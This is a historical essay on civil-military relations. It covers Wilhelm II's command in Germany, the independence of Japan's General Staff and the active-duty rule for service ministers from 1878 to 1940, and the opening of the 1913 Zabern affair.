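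Between 1888 and 1914 eight men served as war minister, while four served as chief of the General Staff and four as chief of the Military Cabinet. General Franz von Wandel, who ran a department in the ministry, wrote in his diary that becoming minister "would be the death of me". He said a minister had to contend with the emperor, the Military Cabinet, the corps commanders and the chief of the General Staff on one side, and the treasury and the Reichstag on the other.

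### How far Wilhelm II commanded

Wilhelm had to coordinate all these offices, but he had neither the patience nor the knowledge to do it. One of his courtiers complained that uniform changes were taking up everyone's time. Wilhelm interfered so much in the annual manoeuvres that the younger Moltke agreed to lead the General Staff only if the emperor took a smaller part in them. The army and navy made no joint plan for war. They exchanged officers to improve relations, but Keyserlingk, a naval officer seconded to the General Staff, found colleagues there who resented the navy's large budget and thought the navy lacked offensive spirit.

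Historians disagree about how much Wilhelm ruled. John Röhl and others argue that he established a "personal rule" in which he and his entourage made the important decisions. Huber and the military historian Wiegand Schmidt-Richberg reject this, although they accept that the chief of the Military Cabinet was very influential. Mombauer is closer to Röhl. Her best example is the younger Moltke's appointment, which Wilhelm insisted on even though the chief of the Military Cabinet, Dietrich von Hülsen-Haeseler, threatened to resign over it. If Wilhelm had been a figurehead and the Military Cabinet had run the army, its chief would presumably have got his way.

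Wiens objects on different grounds, arguing that the emperor's command was "far less absolute than is often assumed" because he shared it with other monarchs. In peacetime the kings of Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg appointed and dismissed their own officers, moved their regiments and decided how to punish their soldiers. This is a useful correction, but it concerns six of the army's 25 corps, and Wilhelm did not share command of the Prussian corps with another monarch.

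Much of the disagreement comes from treating Wilhelm's power over appointments and his direction of policy as one thing. He chose and removed ministers, generals and admirals, sometimes against the advice of everyone around him. There is much less evidence that he gave them a common direction. His behaviour in the war fits this pattern. In the winter of 1914–15 the chancellor and the chief of the General Staff could not agree on whether to concentrate on France or Russia. According to 1914-1918-Online, Wilhelm first avoided the decision and then backed the general, after which the two men's departments stopped working together.

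Schmidt-Richberg thought that only the emperor could have brought the army and navy together. Mombauer replies that Schmidt-Richberg should also have admitted that Wilhelm's personality made him incapable of it. She is probably right about Wilhelm, but a more diligent emperor would have struggled too. He would have had to reconcile the advice of dozens of officers, many of whom saw him separately, without any council or staff whose job was to compare what they told him.

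## Where the general staff reports: Japan, 1878 to 1930

In December 1878 Japan moved the planning and direction of military operations from the army ministry to a new General Staff Office, whose chief reported directly to the emperor. The country had no constitution or parliament yet. A Council of State governed in the emperor's name and had controlled the army through the ministry. *日本军部“统帅权独立”特权的形成* (Liu 刘, 2013) points out that the army's earlier staff bureau had belonged to the ministry. According to the Japan Center for Asian Historical Records (JACAR), the new office's first chief was Yamagata Aritomo, until then the army minister.

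The change soon affected officers' careers. The historian Nagai Kazu (永井) found in the Council's appointment files for 1871 to 1880 that the Council had to approve every appointment before December 1878. From then on, the chief of staff and the army minister jointly submitted army officers' assignments to the emperor, and the Council only issued the appointment letters. The Council still had a role in commissioning and dismissing officers, so for a time there were two channels to the emperor.

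### Rival explanations for 1878

The year before, Saigō Takamori had led former samurai against the government in the Satsuma Rebellion. Takamori, the elder brother of the Saigō who had sailed to Taiwan in 1874, had been both the army's senior general and a leading member of the government. *Uniforms during the Boshin War and Meiji era*, an unsigned Weapons and Warfare article, attributes the new office to the rulers' wish to have no more men like him, who held both civil and military posts and could use their soldiers to seize power. That wish reflected an older fear, since shoguns had ruled Japan for most of the previous seven centuries by keeping military power out of the emperor's hands.

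The army also had practical reasons to create a staff. Chien (簡, 2024), in *日本明治時期軍事制度發展之研究*, traces the office partly to experience of war at home and abroad. Suppressing Saigō had required a large campaign far from Tokyo, and an army of that size needed people to plan such campaigns. But the planners could have worked inside the ministry, as the elder Moltke had in Prussia.

The Takebashi mutiny came closer in time. On the night of 23 August 1878, soldiers of the Imperial Guard in Tokyo, angry about their pay and the lack of rewards for fighting Saigō, rose and tried to take their complaints directly to the emperor. The army punished them more harshly than any later mutineers, and even the much larger revolt of 1936 led to only 19 death sentences. The mutiny must have frightened the generals, but moving the planners out of the ministry would have done little about discontent in the ranks.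 A more obvious response was the Admonition to Soldiers, which Yamagata issued that autumn to teach obedience.

Another possible explanation is that the generals wanted to keep party politicians away from the army, but this better explains why they later defended the arrangement so hard than why it was introduced in 1878. *Drawing Up the Meiji Constitution*, a Nippon.com article, describes how the failure of armed revolt in 1877 strengthened the movement for popular rights, which demanded an elected assembly. In 1878, however, there was no assembly for a party to control, and the government did not promise one until October 1881.

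Many accounts credit or blame Katsura Tarō, a young officer and later prime minister who returned from Germany in 1878, for the general staff's independence. The historian Ernst Presseisen emphasized the German model, arguing that the army remained under unified civilian control as long as French influence prevailed. *Katsura Taro's Experiences in Germany and Kido Takayoshi's Ideas on a Constitution* (Kato, 2017) reports that Katsura studied army administration as military attaché in Berlin and read Lorenz von Stein's book on the army's place in the state. In September 1876 he wrote home that army and politics were two parts of one government, and that separating them would bring disorder and waste. The letter complicates the usual account, though he may have changed his mind in the next two years, or meant that soldiers should have a say in politics, which an independent staff would hardly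 prevent.

The dates are also evidence that Japan did not simply copy Prussia. Japan gave its chief of staff the right to report to the monarch five years before Prussia did, so Katsura could not have brought that rule home.

Saigō's revolt probably best explains the timing, but it does not explain why the rulers let Yamagata combine the kinds of office that had made Saigō dangerous. When Yamagata returned as chief of staff in 1884, he was also home minister, in charge of the police. He had a personal interest in an office that answered to no other minister, and his colleagues evidently trusted him with it.

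### The Rescript and the constitution

In January 1882, three months after the promise of an assembly, the emperor issued the Rescript to Soldiers and Sailors. In it he recounted how warriors had usurped the throne's military power, and he declared that he would never again give the supreme command to a subject. Soldiers were to stay out of politics and treat a superior's order as the emperor's own. He handed the text to the army minister in person, without the signature of the chancellor who headed the Council of State. The Rescript was a moral instruction and gave the General Staff no new powers, but every recruit learned it, and learned from it that he owed obedience to the emperor rather than to a government.

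The constitution followed in 1889. Itō Hirobumi, who led the drafting, also wrote an official commentary on it. Three articles mattered most for the army and navy:

| Article | Provision | Itō's commentary |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | The emperor has supreme command of the army and navy | The General Staff Office exists so that the emperor can direct the forces personally |
| 12 | The emperor determines their organization and peacetime strength | He does so with the advice of responsible ministers, and the Diet may not interfere |
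| 55 | Each minister advises the emperor and is responsible for his advice; laws, ordinances and rescripts on affairs of state need a minister's countersignature | Affairs of state must go through the cabinet and its departments |

Article 55 made no exception for military orders. In the chapter *The Ministers of State and the Privy Council*, Itō wrote that affairs of state could pass "through no other medium whatever" than the cabinet and departments. An order without a countersignature had no effect, and a minister could not excuse bad advice by saying the emperor had ordered it.

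The exception had to rest on the words "affairs of the State", much as the Prussian crown had relied on "acts of government". If commanding troops was not an affair of state, Article 55 did not apply to it. Itō's commentary gives this reading some support, since he mentioned ministers' advice under Article 12 but not under Article 11, but he never said outright that ministers had no part in command.

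The General Staff was more than ten years old when Japan adopted its constitution. Tamura (田村, 2010), in *戦争論の系譜（2）*, argues that this order helped make the Japanese staff different from the German one, which he dates to a decade after Germany's constitution. Article 76, in the National Diet Library text, kept existing regulations in force so far as they did not conflict with the constitution. The staff therefore kept its right of direct access to the emperor if command fell outside Article 55, but whether it did was disputed.

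Itō also explained why the prime minister had so little authority over his colleagues. He rejected joint cabinet responsibility as a general rule because a party that held a cabinet together might overrule the emperor. But he expected ministers to deliberate together and share responsibility on important domestic and foreign matters.

### Reports, staffs and signatures

The cabinet ordinance of December 1889 required the army or navy minister to inform the prime minister when officers reported directly to the emperor on military secrets or command, unless the emperor chose to refer the matter to the cabinet. The prime minister was thus entitled to hear about a command decision but not to take part in it. A rule of 1885 had mentioned direct reports only by the chief of staff. The 1889 ordinance did not name an officer, and the service ministers took this to mean that they could report directly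 as well. An army minister could then settle a matter with the emperor before the rest of the cabinet had discussed it.

The navy took longer to win its independence. In 1886 the government put army and navy planning under one chief, an imperial prince. It moved the navy's staff back under the navy minister in 1889, though JACAR notes that the army's chief of staff remained in charge of command for both services. In May 1893 the navy got its own general staff directly under the emperor, and neither service had to take the other's orders in peacetime. This protected the navy from the larger and politically stronger army, but it meant that nobody below the emperor could make the two staffs adopt the same plan.

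In 1907 Itō and his allies tried to strengthen the prime minister. An ordinance on official documents required him to countersign every imperial ordinance, including those on the army and navy, which until then had usually needed only the service minister's signature. Yamagata and the services objected. That September the emperor approved a new kind of rule, the military ordinance (*gunrei*), for matters of supreme command. If the services published one, only the army or navy minister countersigned it. The rule that created military ordinances was issued as Military Ordinance No. 1, so the prime minister did not countersign it. The services could also decide, in the first instance, whether a new regulation was a matter of command.

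### What Japan added to the Prussian model

Japan took from Prussia the division between command and administration, a general staff outside the ministry, and direct access to the monarch. It did not copy the Military Cabinet. The army ministry kept a large role in appointments, so a Japanese army minister had more control over officers' careers than his Prussian counterpart.

In other respects Japan went further. Article 12 let the emperor fix the army's peacetime strength, which in Germany required a law. The Diet still voted on new spending, but it had no chance to debate a law on the army's size. Before the Diet first met, Japan's founders had in effect settled in the emperor's favour the kind of dispute over the army that Prussia's king and parliament had fought in the 1860s.

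Arakuni's legal history of government and command in Japan, *明治憲法における「国務」と「統帥」* (荒邦, 2013), sets out the German theory Japanese jurists borrowed to defend independent command. The theory held that war takes place outside a country's own legal order, and that an army has to respond to the enemy without waiting for a minister's approval. As in Germany, the need for speed was a much weaker argument for decisions made away from the battlefield, such as how many cruisers to build over the next six years.

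Japanese jurists disagreed about where the exemption came from. Soejima Giichi thought it followed from the nature of command, while Sasaki Sōichi derived it from custom that had developed since the constitution took effect. At least one of their contemporaries held that even military ordinances needed a proper countersignature.

The political thinker Yoshino Sakuzō called the result a "dual government" (Shimizu, 2013, *The Soldier's Paths toward Public Administration in Modern Japan*). Shimizu also cites the American political scientist Samuel Huntington's point that officers could use their political influence to extend their power into civil affairs, while civilians had no authority in military ones.

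### Who decided the size of the forces

Most jurists accepted that operations under Article 11 lay outside the ministers' responsibility. The harder question was who advised the emperor on organization and strength under Article 12. In May 1930, with the navy in the middle of a quarrel over exactly this, the army compiled a study of the competing answers. Arakuni identifies two of the scholars behind them:

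| Reading | Operations (Article 11) | Organization and strength (Article 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Nakano Tomio, Waseda University | Cabinet | Cabinet |
| Minobe Tatsukichi, Tokyo Imperial University | General staffs | Cabinet |
| The army's own position | General staffs | Where command and government overlap, both must agree |
| A stricter military view | General staffs | Service ministers only, on defence and force levels |

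The army officially accepted that the government had a part in Article 12. It insisted only that the government could not decide alone, because a cabinet thinking about peacetime budgets might leave the staff unable to fight a war. Later accounts often say the services put both Articles 11 and 12 outside the cabinet's authority. This matches the last reading in the table, which the army's study rejected as too rigid.

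Requiring both sides to agree gave the staff a veto. It also left open what would happen if they disagreed, a gap Bismarck had exploited in Prussia. Arakuni traces this reading to the Meiji-era jurist Ariga Nagao, who taught at the services' staff colleges and admired how the two sides had to work together. The army's ministry and staff had usually reached agreement by negotiating, without deciding which of them had the final say.

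Minobe had the better textual argument. Itō's commentary put Article 12 under responsible ministers, and the cabinet prepared the budget that paid for new ships and regiments. Navy practice also supported him. Yamanashi Katsunoshin, the navy vice-minister in 1930, recalled after the war that the navy minister had always answered for the fleet's size and submitted it to the cabinet, while the staff stayed out of budget negotiations. Yamanashi had favoured the disputed treaty, so he had a reason to remember it this way. Treaty opponents pointed to navy regulations that required the staff's consent.

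Minobe's reading was also more limited than his opponents suggested. He left operations to the general staffs, so even if his view had prevailed completely, the cabinet could not have ordered an army to halt. Nakano's view would have given the cabinet that power, but he thought the constitution could work properly only once command came under the ministers.

### The London treaty, 1930

The Washington treaty of 1922 had limited Japan's battleships to 60% of the American or British total. In January 1930 the naval powers met in London to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The Japanese navy wanted 70%. Its planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be about 1.5 times the size of the defending fleet. The American fleet would be about 1.4 times the size of Japan's at 70% and about 1.7 times at 60%, so they believed Japan could defend itself at the higher ratio but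 not at the lower one.

The compromise gave Japan 69.75% overall but only 60% in heavy cruisers, the most powerful of these ships. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi decided to accept it because he wanted to save money and stay on good terms with Britain and the United States. The navy ministry went along with him, but the chief of the navy staff, Katō Kanji, and his deputy, Suetsugu Nobumasa, did not. Both had opposed the battleship ratio at Washington eight years earlier.

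Katō tried to use his direct access to the emperor, but Suzuki Kantarō, the grand chamberlain and Katō's predecessor as chief of staff, persuaded him to wait. Katō got his audience on 2 April, a day after the cabinet had approved its instructions to the delegates. The right to report to the emperor was less useful when a court official could influence the timing.

Japan signed the treaty on 22 April. The opposition Seiyūkai, which had lost the February election badly and saw a chance to bring Hamaguchi down, accused him of infringing the supreme command by settling the navy's strength against the navy staff's advice. Minobe had published an article on 21 April arguing that the decision belonged to the cabinet. The army staff, worried about a precedent for cuts in its own forces, encouraged the navy staff to resist. In May the navy staff claimed that its chief and the navy minister had to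 advise the emperor jointly on Article 12. According to Arakuni, this departed from the navy's own custom. Yamanashi remembered that the navy took no interest in constitutional theory until the politicians drew it in.

Hamaguchi won, with a large majority in the lower house and the support of most newspapers. He defended the treaty partly with Minobe's arguments. Katō resigned in June. The Privy Council, which had to examine the treaty, held it up until Hamaguchi threatened to have its president and vice-president dismissed. Japan ratified the treaty in October.

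The legal question remained unsettled. The navy ended its internal dispute with an order that it would handle force levels by existing custom and that the minister and the chief of staff should agree. The ministry's draft had named the minister as the one who decided, but the final text named no one and did not provide for a disagreement, even though one had caused the crisis. The cabinet had obtained its treaty, but in 1933 the navy rewrote its rules so that the staff proposed the size of the fleet, which put the staff in a stronger position for the next treaty.

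On 14 November 1930 a right-wing gunman shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station. He died of his wounds the following August.

### The campaign against Minobe

Minobe's view of Article 12 was part of a wider theory that the state was a legal person and the emperor its highest organ, who used his powers under the constitution and for the state's purposes. Under this theory, the emperor could hardly have private military powers that no responsible official was allowed to discuss. The theory was dominant among jurists for years, and it helped to justify cabinets led by the party that controlled the lower house.

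In 1935 Kikuchi Takeo, a retired general in the House of Peers, denounced Minobe's theory as treason. Prime Minister Okada Keisuke at first defended it, then gave in. His government banned Minobe's books and declared that sovereignty belonged to the emperor himself, and Minobe resigned from the House of Peers.

Party politicians shared responsibility with the military. Arakuni draws on the historian Tsutsui Kiyotada, who places the attacks of 1930 and 1935 in a series that began in 1926, when politicians accused a government of failing to protect the throne's dignity. Under universal male suffrage, an accusation of disloyalty to the emperor could excite voters more than a dispute over policy, and party politicians learned to use such accusations against each other. In 1930 the Seiyūkai helped turn a disagreement over cruisers into a charge that an elected government was violating the emperor's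 rights.

Danny Orbach's chapter *Gold-Eating Monsters* takes its name from the novelist Shiba Ryōtarō, who compared the army, protected by the prerogative of supreme command, to a ravenous beast of Chinese legend. Orbach thinks postwar writers went too far in blaming the prerogative for every disaster from the early Meiji years to 1945, though he agrees that its flaws encouraged later insubordination. The London quarrel supports his caution. Hamaguchi had votes, public support and a navy minister who did not resign, so he prevailed under the same constitution and much the same rules that later governments blamed for their helplessness.

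## Who may be a service minister: Japan, 1900 to 1940

Either the army or the navy could stop a cabinet from forming, or bring down an existing one, by leaving its ministry vacant. If Hamaguchi's navy minister had resigned over the London treaty, Hamaguchi would have needed another admiral willing to serve, and the navy might not have offered one.

### How a service withheld its minister

The active-duty rule was in force from 1900 to 1913 and again from 1936. It worked as a veto in this way:

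1. A cabinet could not function for long without an army minister and a navy minister.
2. Only generals and admirals on active service qualified.
3. The services controlled those officers' postings and promotions, and largely decided when they went into the reserve.
4. An officer who agreed to join a cabinet against his seniors' wishes could find himself in the reserve before he took office, and so no longer eligible.
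5. If the seniors recommended nobody, the prime minister had nobody to appoint.

The rule did not specify who recommended a minister. In the army, by custom, the outgoing army minister, the chief of the General Staff and the inspector-general of military training did so. In the navy, the outgoing minister usually chose his successor. A prime minister who was refused could ask the emperor to order an officer to serve, but this would involve the throne in a political quarrel.

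### Yamagata's ordinance of 1900

In May 1900, Prime Minister Yamagata Aritomo introduced a rule that the army and navy ministers and their deputies had to be generals or admirals on active service. The rule appeared as a note to the staffing tables in the ordinances that organized the two ministries. The Diet had no vote on it, because the emperor could organize government departments by ordinance.

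For much of the 1890s the ordinances did not require a service minister to be an officer, though in practice every one was. Saigō Tsugumichi, the navy minister who signed the constitution, was an army general. The political parties were weak, so nobody had much reason to write the custom into the ordinances. But in June 1898 party politicians formed a cabinet for the first time. The emperor kept the existing army and navy ministers in office, and the cabinet collapsed within months, but a later party government might have looked for a general who supported it. Several retired generals had already entered politics as critics of the government.

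Serving officers could not join parties, so the active-duty rule also kept party members out of the two ministries. This was the best argument for the rule, because the emperor had told soldiers in 1882 to stay out of politics, and a minister who belonged to a party might promote officers who shared his views. The rule also ensured that the minister had current knowledge of the service.

The rule that service ministers had to be on the active list tended to exclude the generals with the most experience of civilian government. Shimizu cites an ordinance of 1888 that moved officers into the reserve if they took a full-time civil post outside the army or navy. Exceptions came later, but a general who had governed a colony or run a civilian department was often no longer on the active list.

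### Uehara and the two divisions, 1912

In late 1912 the cabinet of Saionji Kinmochi, who led the Seiyūkai party, was trying to cut spending. The army wanted two more divisions, and the navy also wanted to expand. Army leaders were divided. According to the National Diet Library's *The Issue of Increasing the Army by Two Divisions*, Yamagata and General Terauchi Masatake wanted a compromise with the Seiyūkai, but Katsura Tarō, whose political career had stalled, saw a chance to return to power and urged Army Minister Uehara Yūsaku to insist on the divisions.

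Uehara put the demand to the cabinet on 30 November, on his own initiative. His colleagues voted against it, and he submitted his resignation directly to the emperor. The army recommended no successor, and the whole cabinet resigned on 5 December. Uehara, encouraged by an ambitious politician, had set off a crisis that the army's most senior figure had tried to avoid.

Katsura became prime minister and immediately had the same problem with the navy. Navy Minister Saitō Makoto would not stay without a promise of money for ships. Katsura obtained an imperial order telling Saitō to remain, and he obeyed. The order contributed to Katsura's fall, because his opponents accused him of hiding behind the throne. Crowds gathered outside the House of Representatives in February 1913, riots followed in Tokyo, and Katsura resigned after about two months in office.

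### The relaxation of 1913

The next prime minister, Admiral Yamamoto Gonnohyōe, depended on the Seiyūkai, which wanted to prevent another such crisis. In June 1913 his government removed the active-service requirement from the ordinances. A minister still had to be a general or an admiral, but he could now come from the reserve, where the service had much less control over his career.

The chief of the General Staff protested directly to the emperor. Army Minister Kigoshi Yasutsuna, who had accepted the change against the wishes of his own officers, resigned later that month. The army then moved some of the ministry's responsibilities, including much of the work on mobilization, to the General Staff, which meant that any outsider a prime minister appointed as army minister would control less.

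### Kiyoura and the navy, 1914

The new rule was soon tested. In March 1914 a scandal over bribes to naval officers led the Diet's two houses to disagree about money for warships, so no budget passed. The previous year's budget, which stayed in force, did not cover the new ships. Yamamoto's cabinet fell, and the emperor asked Kiyoura Keigo, a former official close to Yamagata, to form another.

Kiyoura wanted Vice Admiral Katō Tomosaburō as navy minister. Katō asked him to promise the money for the ships, either by calling a special session of the Diet or by spending it on the government's own responsibility. Kiyoura refused, the navy offered no other candidate, and in April he gave up trying to form a cabinet.

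The 1913 rule allowed him to appoint a reserve admiral, so the navy's refusal did not legally prevent him from forming a cabinet. But he was in a weak position to fight the navy. No party majority supported him, and a reserve admiral who joined him would have had to run a hostile ministry for a government that might not last.

### Twenty-three years without a reserve minister

No prime minister between 1913 and 1936 appointed a reserve officer to either post, even though party leaders headed most of the cabinets from 1924 to 1932 and several had large majorities. Prime ministers came closest with the navy. Hara Takashi and later Hamaguchi, both civilians, took temporary charge of the navy ministry while its minister was abroad for the conferences at Washington and London. The army refused to treat this as a precedent, and when its own minister fell ill in 1930, another general stood in for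 him.

Shimizu mentions that the services made their own plans for the possibility of civilian ministers, and by the 1920s the army had reluctantly accepted that it might have to give up the post of army minister. But the party prime ministers did not force it to do so. They and their army ministers preferred to avoid a sudden change in the rules and to control the army through the minister.

This worked while the minister was strong and wanted to cooperate. The best example is Ugaki Kazushige, who was army minister several times between 1924 and 1931. Kokugakuin University's examiners, summarizing Takasugi Yōhei's doctoral thesis on Ugaki, credit him with helping to build a stable system in which politicians had the upper hand. In 1925 he abolished four army divisions, whereas Uehara had brought down a cabinet to get two new ones. A reserve general or a civilian could hardly have made the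 army accept the cuts.

Ugaki's own appointment in 1924 had raised the question of who chose the minister. Uehara, by then a field marshal, and his followers wanted the marshals to have a larger role. Yamaguchi writes in *The Political System of Internal Control in Japanese Army* that Ugaki rejected selection by either the marshals or the council of three chiefs. He wanted a powerful minister who could work with party cabinets, but he also defended the independence of supreme command. The arrangement therefore depended heavily on the minister's personality and gave later prime ministers no formal power to choose a minister like Ugaki.

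The historian Marius Jansen calls the relaxation a "significant, though temporary, step forward". It may have had some effect even though nobody used it, because a service that knows the prime minister can turn to a retired general has a reason to moderate its demands. But there is little direct evidence that this happened, and Kiyoura's failure counts against it. The party governments' success in the 1920s probably owed more to their electoral strength and to cooperative ministers.

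### The rule returns, 1936

The army used its veto again before the rule was restored. After a mutiny in Tokyo in February 1936, the diplomat Hirota Kōki tried to form a government. The Press' *Dissension in Japan* (1936), a report sent from Tokyo on 6 March, describes army leaders complaining that Hirota's list gave heavy industry too much influence and made their military policy impossible. They intended to leave the army ministry vacant unless he chose other colleagues, and Terauchi Hisaichi, who had agreed to be army minister, withdrew. Hirota dropped several of his choices, including Yoshida Shigeru for foreign minister, and the army then let Terauchi serve.

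Hirota could still have appointed a reserve general that March, but soldiers had occupied the centre of the capital days earlier, and he needed a minister the army would obey.

Two months later his government restored the active-duty rule. JACAR's *Revision of Government Organization for Ministry of War (Committee)* (1936) shows that the Privy Council called a meeting for 13 May to consider the amended ordinances of both ministries. The rule took effect that month.

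The army's stated reason was discipline. It had just forced several generals into retirement, including Araki Sadao and Mazaki Jinzaburō, whom the mutineers admired, and under the rule of 1913 any of them could have returned as army minister. The army had reason to fear this, since both men still had followers. But the restored rule excluded every reserve general. A ban on officers who had retired over the mutiny would have kept them out without giving the services a veto over cabinets.

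### Ugaki's failure, January 1937

Hirota's government lasted less than a year. In the Diet on 21 January 1937, the Seiyūkai deputy Hamada Kunimatsu attacked the army for meddling in politics. Terauchi replied that some of Hamada's words sounded like an insult to soldiers, and Hamada challenged him to identify one. Woodhead's *Cabinet Crisis*, a newspaper article written from Shanghai that month, recounts that Terauchi left the chamber angrily and that Hirota obtained a two-day suspension of the Diet.

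Terauchi wanted to dissolve the Diet, but Navy Minister Nagano Osami would not support him. Time's *Japan* says Nagano refused because he thought the current deputies were more likely to approve three billion yen for the two services than new ones elected by angry voters. Hirota could not reconcile his two service ministers and resigned on 23 January.

The emperor then summoned Ugaki to form a cabinet. Politicians who wanted to restore party influence and good relations abroad had been promoting him as prime minister for years, which made him unpopular with many officers. The head of the military police stopped Ugaki's car on the way to the palace and urged him to decline. Ugaki continued to the palace and accepted in the early hours of 25 January.

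Colonel Ishiwara Kanji of the General Staff, one of the planners of the Mukden attack, led the campaign against Ugaki. The National Diet Library's *Stillbirth of the UGAKI Cabinet* gives two of the objections. Officers suspected Ugaki of involvement in a plot to seize power in March 1931, and they thought he was too close to the parties and big business to reform politics. The first objection is hard to take at face value from Ishiwara, who had defied the government six months after that plot. The three chiefs then decided to recommend nobody as army minister.

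Ugaki was a general, but he had been in the reserve since 1931, when he became governor-general of Korea. The 1913 rule would have let him take the army ministry himself, but he now needed an active officer, and Koiso Kuniaki, who commanded the army in Korea, turned him down. Ugaki considered asking for an imperial order like the one that had kept Saitō in office in 1912, but court officials feared further violence and would not help. On 29 January he gave up, telling the emperor in writing that his order to form a cabinet "had been obstructed by Your Majesty's Army". When an aide told reporters that Ugaki thought this might have violated the emperor's will, the censors banned the article.

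Woodhead, writing two days before the end, had noticed the same contradiction. The army constantly declared its loyalty to the throne, yet it could prevent the man the emperor had chosen from taking office. He also pointed out that the veto was risky for the army. It had asked for a record budget and needed a cabinet that could get the Diet to approve it, so it could not go on refusing indefinitely.

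On 2 February Hayashi Senjūrō became prime minister with the army's support. He had been the commander in Korea in 1931, when Japanese troops crossed the Yalu without the emperor's sanction.

### Hata and Yonai, 1940

In August 1939 the emperor overruled the army's choice of army minister. General Abe Nobuyuki, the new prime minister, was forming a cabinet, and the army wanted Tada Hayao. The emperor insisted on Hata Shunroku, a general he trusted, and the army accepted him. When Abe's government collapsed in January 1940, the emperor took the unusual step of recommending a successor himself, Admiral Yonai Mitsumasa, who had opposed an alliance with Germany when he was navy minister.

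Many army officers detested Yonai. After Germany defeated France that summer, they wanted to ally with Germany and advance into Southeast Asia, and he stood in the way of both. They preferred Konoe Fumimaro, a former prime minister who had made himself available by resigning as president of the Privy Council on 24 June. Konoe asked Mutō Akira, director of the army ministry's Military Affairs Bureau, whether the army meant to overthrow the cabinet.

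Mutō, Vice-Minister Anami Korechika and Colonel Iwakuro Hideo had also chosen Tōjō Hideki as the next army minister, largely to stop the emperor from imposing his own candidate again. The emperor preferred General Nishio Toshizō because Tōjō had never commanded a division. The three chiefs formally approved their subordinates' choice.

On 4 July the chief of the General Staff, Prince Kan'in, demanded in writing that Hata resign. Hata was worried about how the emperor would see this, so he first sent Anami and Mutō to suggest that the whole cabinet step down, which would have hidden the army's part in its fall. Yonai refused and on 16 July made Hata say whether he was leaving. Hata resigned, the army declined to name a successor, and the cabinet fell that day.

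Hata then told the emperor that Tōjō would succeed him as army minister. By convention the incoming prime minister reported this choice, and the emperor rebuked Hata for doing so himself. But because Hata's report was formal, the emperor did not feel able to reject Tōjō. Konoe became prime minister with Tōjō as his army minister.

### How much the rule mattered

The table includes two occasions when the emperor overruled a service:

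| Cabinet | Who qualified as minister | What the service wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saionji, December 1912 | Active officers | Army: two more divisions | Cabinet falls; the Diet funds the divisions in 1915 |
| Katsura, December 1912 | Active officers | Navy: money for ships | Emperor orders the navy minister to stay |
| Kiyoura, April 1914 | Active or reserve officers | Navy: money for ships | No cabinet forms |
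| Hirota, March 1936 | Active or reserve officers | Army: different colleagues for its minister | Hirota changes his list and takes office |
| Ugaki, January 1937 | Active officers | Army: a different prime minister | No cabinet forms |
| Abe, August 1939 | Active officers | Army: Tada as minister | Emperor insists on Hata |
| Yonai, July 1940 | Active officers | Army: Konoe as prime minister and an alliance with Germany | Cabinet falls |

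In the older view, the active-duty rule was the army's main weapon against civilian government. Tsutsui Kiyotada and other revisionist historians think custom and the agreement of the three chiefs mattered more. The events of 1914 and March 1936 support them, because a service got what it wanted even though reserve officers were eligible. No prime minister appointed a reserve officer in the twenty-three years when the rules allowed it, which also supports them. If senior officers were united, a minister from outside their ranks would have had trouble getting the army to follow him, whatever the ordinance allowed.

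The custom was not very firm either. Ugaki had rejected the three chiefs' right to choose the minister in 1924, and in 1940 their subordinates chose for them. Yamaguchi instead emphasizes the army minister's increased authority, arguing that army leaders used it to block Ugaki in 1937. Ugaki himself had worked to increase that authority in the 1920s.

The revisionist argument is weakest in Ugaki's case. Unlike Kiyoura and Hirota, he was a general with long experience of running the army ministry, and before May 1936 he could have appointed himself army minister. The restored rule removed this option and left him dependent on the emperor's help. The National Diet Library calls the rule an insurmountable hurdle. That may be too strong, since Ishiwara's group would also have fought a minister from the reserve, and a year after the mutiny the court took the threat of violence seriously. But Ugaki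 had defied the army's warnings for four days, and under the old rule he would probably at least have taken office.

Yonai would probably have fallen even if the rules had allowed him to look for a retired general to replace Hata. Konoe was ready to take over, and Germany's victories had made Yonai's policy of neutrality unpopular well beyond the army.

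## Who answers for soldiers' conduct: Zabern, 1913

In November 1913 a German colonel had 27 civilians arrested in the Alsatian town of Zabern (now Saverne), and neither the local authorities nor the Reichstag could make him answer for it. This happened even though the German army, unlike Japan's, could not bring down a cabinet by refusing to supply an army minister.

Germany took Alsace and part of Lorraine from France in 1871. The emperor ruled the territory directly through a governor, and although it got its own parliament in 1911, it never became a full state like Bavaria. Its recruits served in the Prussian army. Zabern was an unlikely place for trouble. Szlanta (2018), in *„Godzina Marsa” w Alzacji. Afera Zabern 1913/1914*, describes a town of 8,000 to 9,000 people whose largest institution was its garrison, two battalions of the 99th Infantry Regiment. Soldiers married local women,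 retired officers settled there, and until 1912 the district sent a pro-government conservative to the Reichstag.

### Forstner and the recruits

On 28 October 1913 Lieutenant Günter von Forstner, aged twenty, told new recruits to use their weapons if townspeople attacked them, and offered ten marks to anyone who killed an attacker. A non-commissioned officer promised three marks more. Forstner called such people *Wackes*, an insulting word for Alsatians meaning roughly "lout". Regimental orders had banned the word since 1903. A local newspaper printed the story on 6 November, and a crowd gathered outside Forstner's lodgings that evening.

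On 9 November another crowd followed him through the streets. He later said that people had thrown about twenty stones the size of hens' eggs. The town called out its fire brigade, but the firemen were reluctant to spray their neighbours, and someone cut the hoses. Rain eventually dispersed the crowd.

The army could easily have settled the matter at this stage. It confined Forstner to his quarters for six days but did not announce the punishment, so the town assumed he had gone unpunished. Count Karl von Wedel, the governor, suggested moving him to another unit, and the army refused. Forstner then went about town with an escort of four armed soldiers. The regiment's commander, Colonel Ernst von Reuter, asked to resign and went on leave, but for reasons that remain unknown, Wilhelm II turned down the request and the Military Cabinet telegraphed Reuter to come back. The townspeople took his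 return as a provocation.

The army was harder on the soldiers it suspected of talking to the press. On 11 December a military court sentenced three Alsatians to between three and six weeks' arrest for telling outsiders what Forstner had said about the French flag.

### The arrests of 28 November

Reuter had been asking the civil authorities for weeks to stop people from jeering at his officers. On 28 November he acted himself, putting machine guns in the streets and sending out an infantry company under Lieutenant Schad, with drums beating and bayonets fixed. Most of the people they arrested were passers-by. Szlanta lists a fireman who had taken the drums for a fire alarm, a student hurrying for a train, a man with toothache on his way to the pharmacy, and the editor of a conservative newspaper. The soldiers also took a judge and a prosecutor who were leaving work, but soon released them.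 The others, the youngest of them fifteen, spent the night in an unheated barracks cellar of about twenty square metres. A civilian judge released them one by one the next morning.

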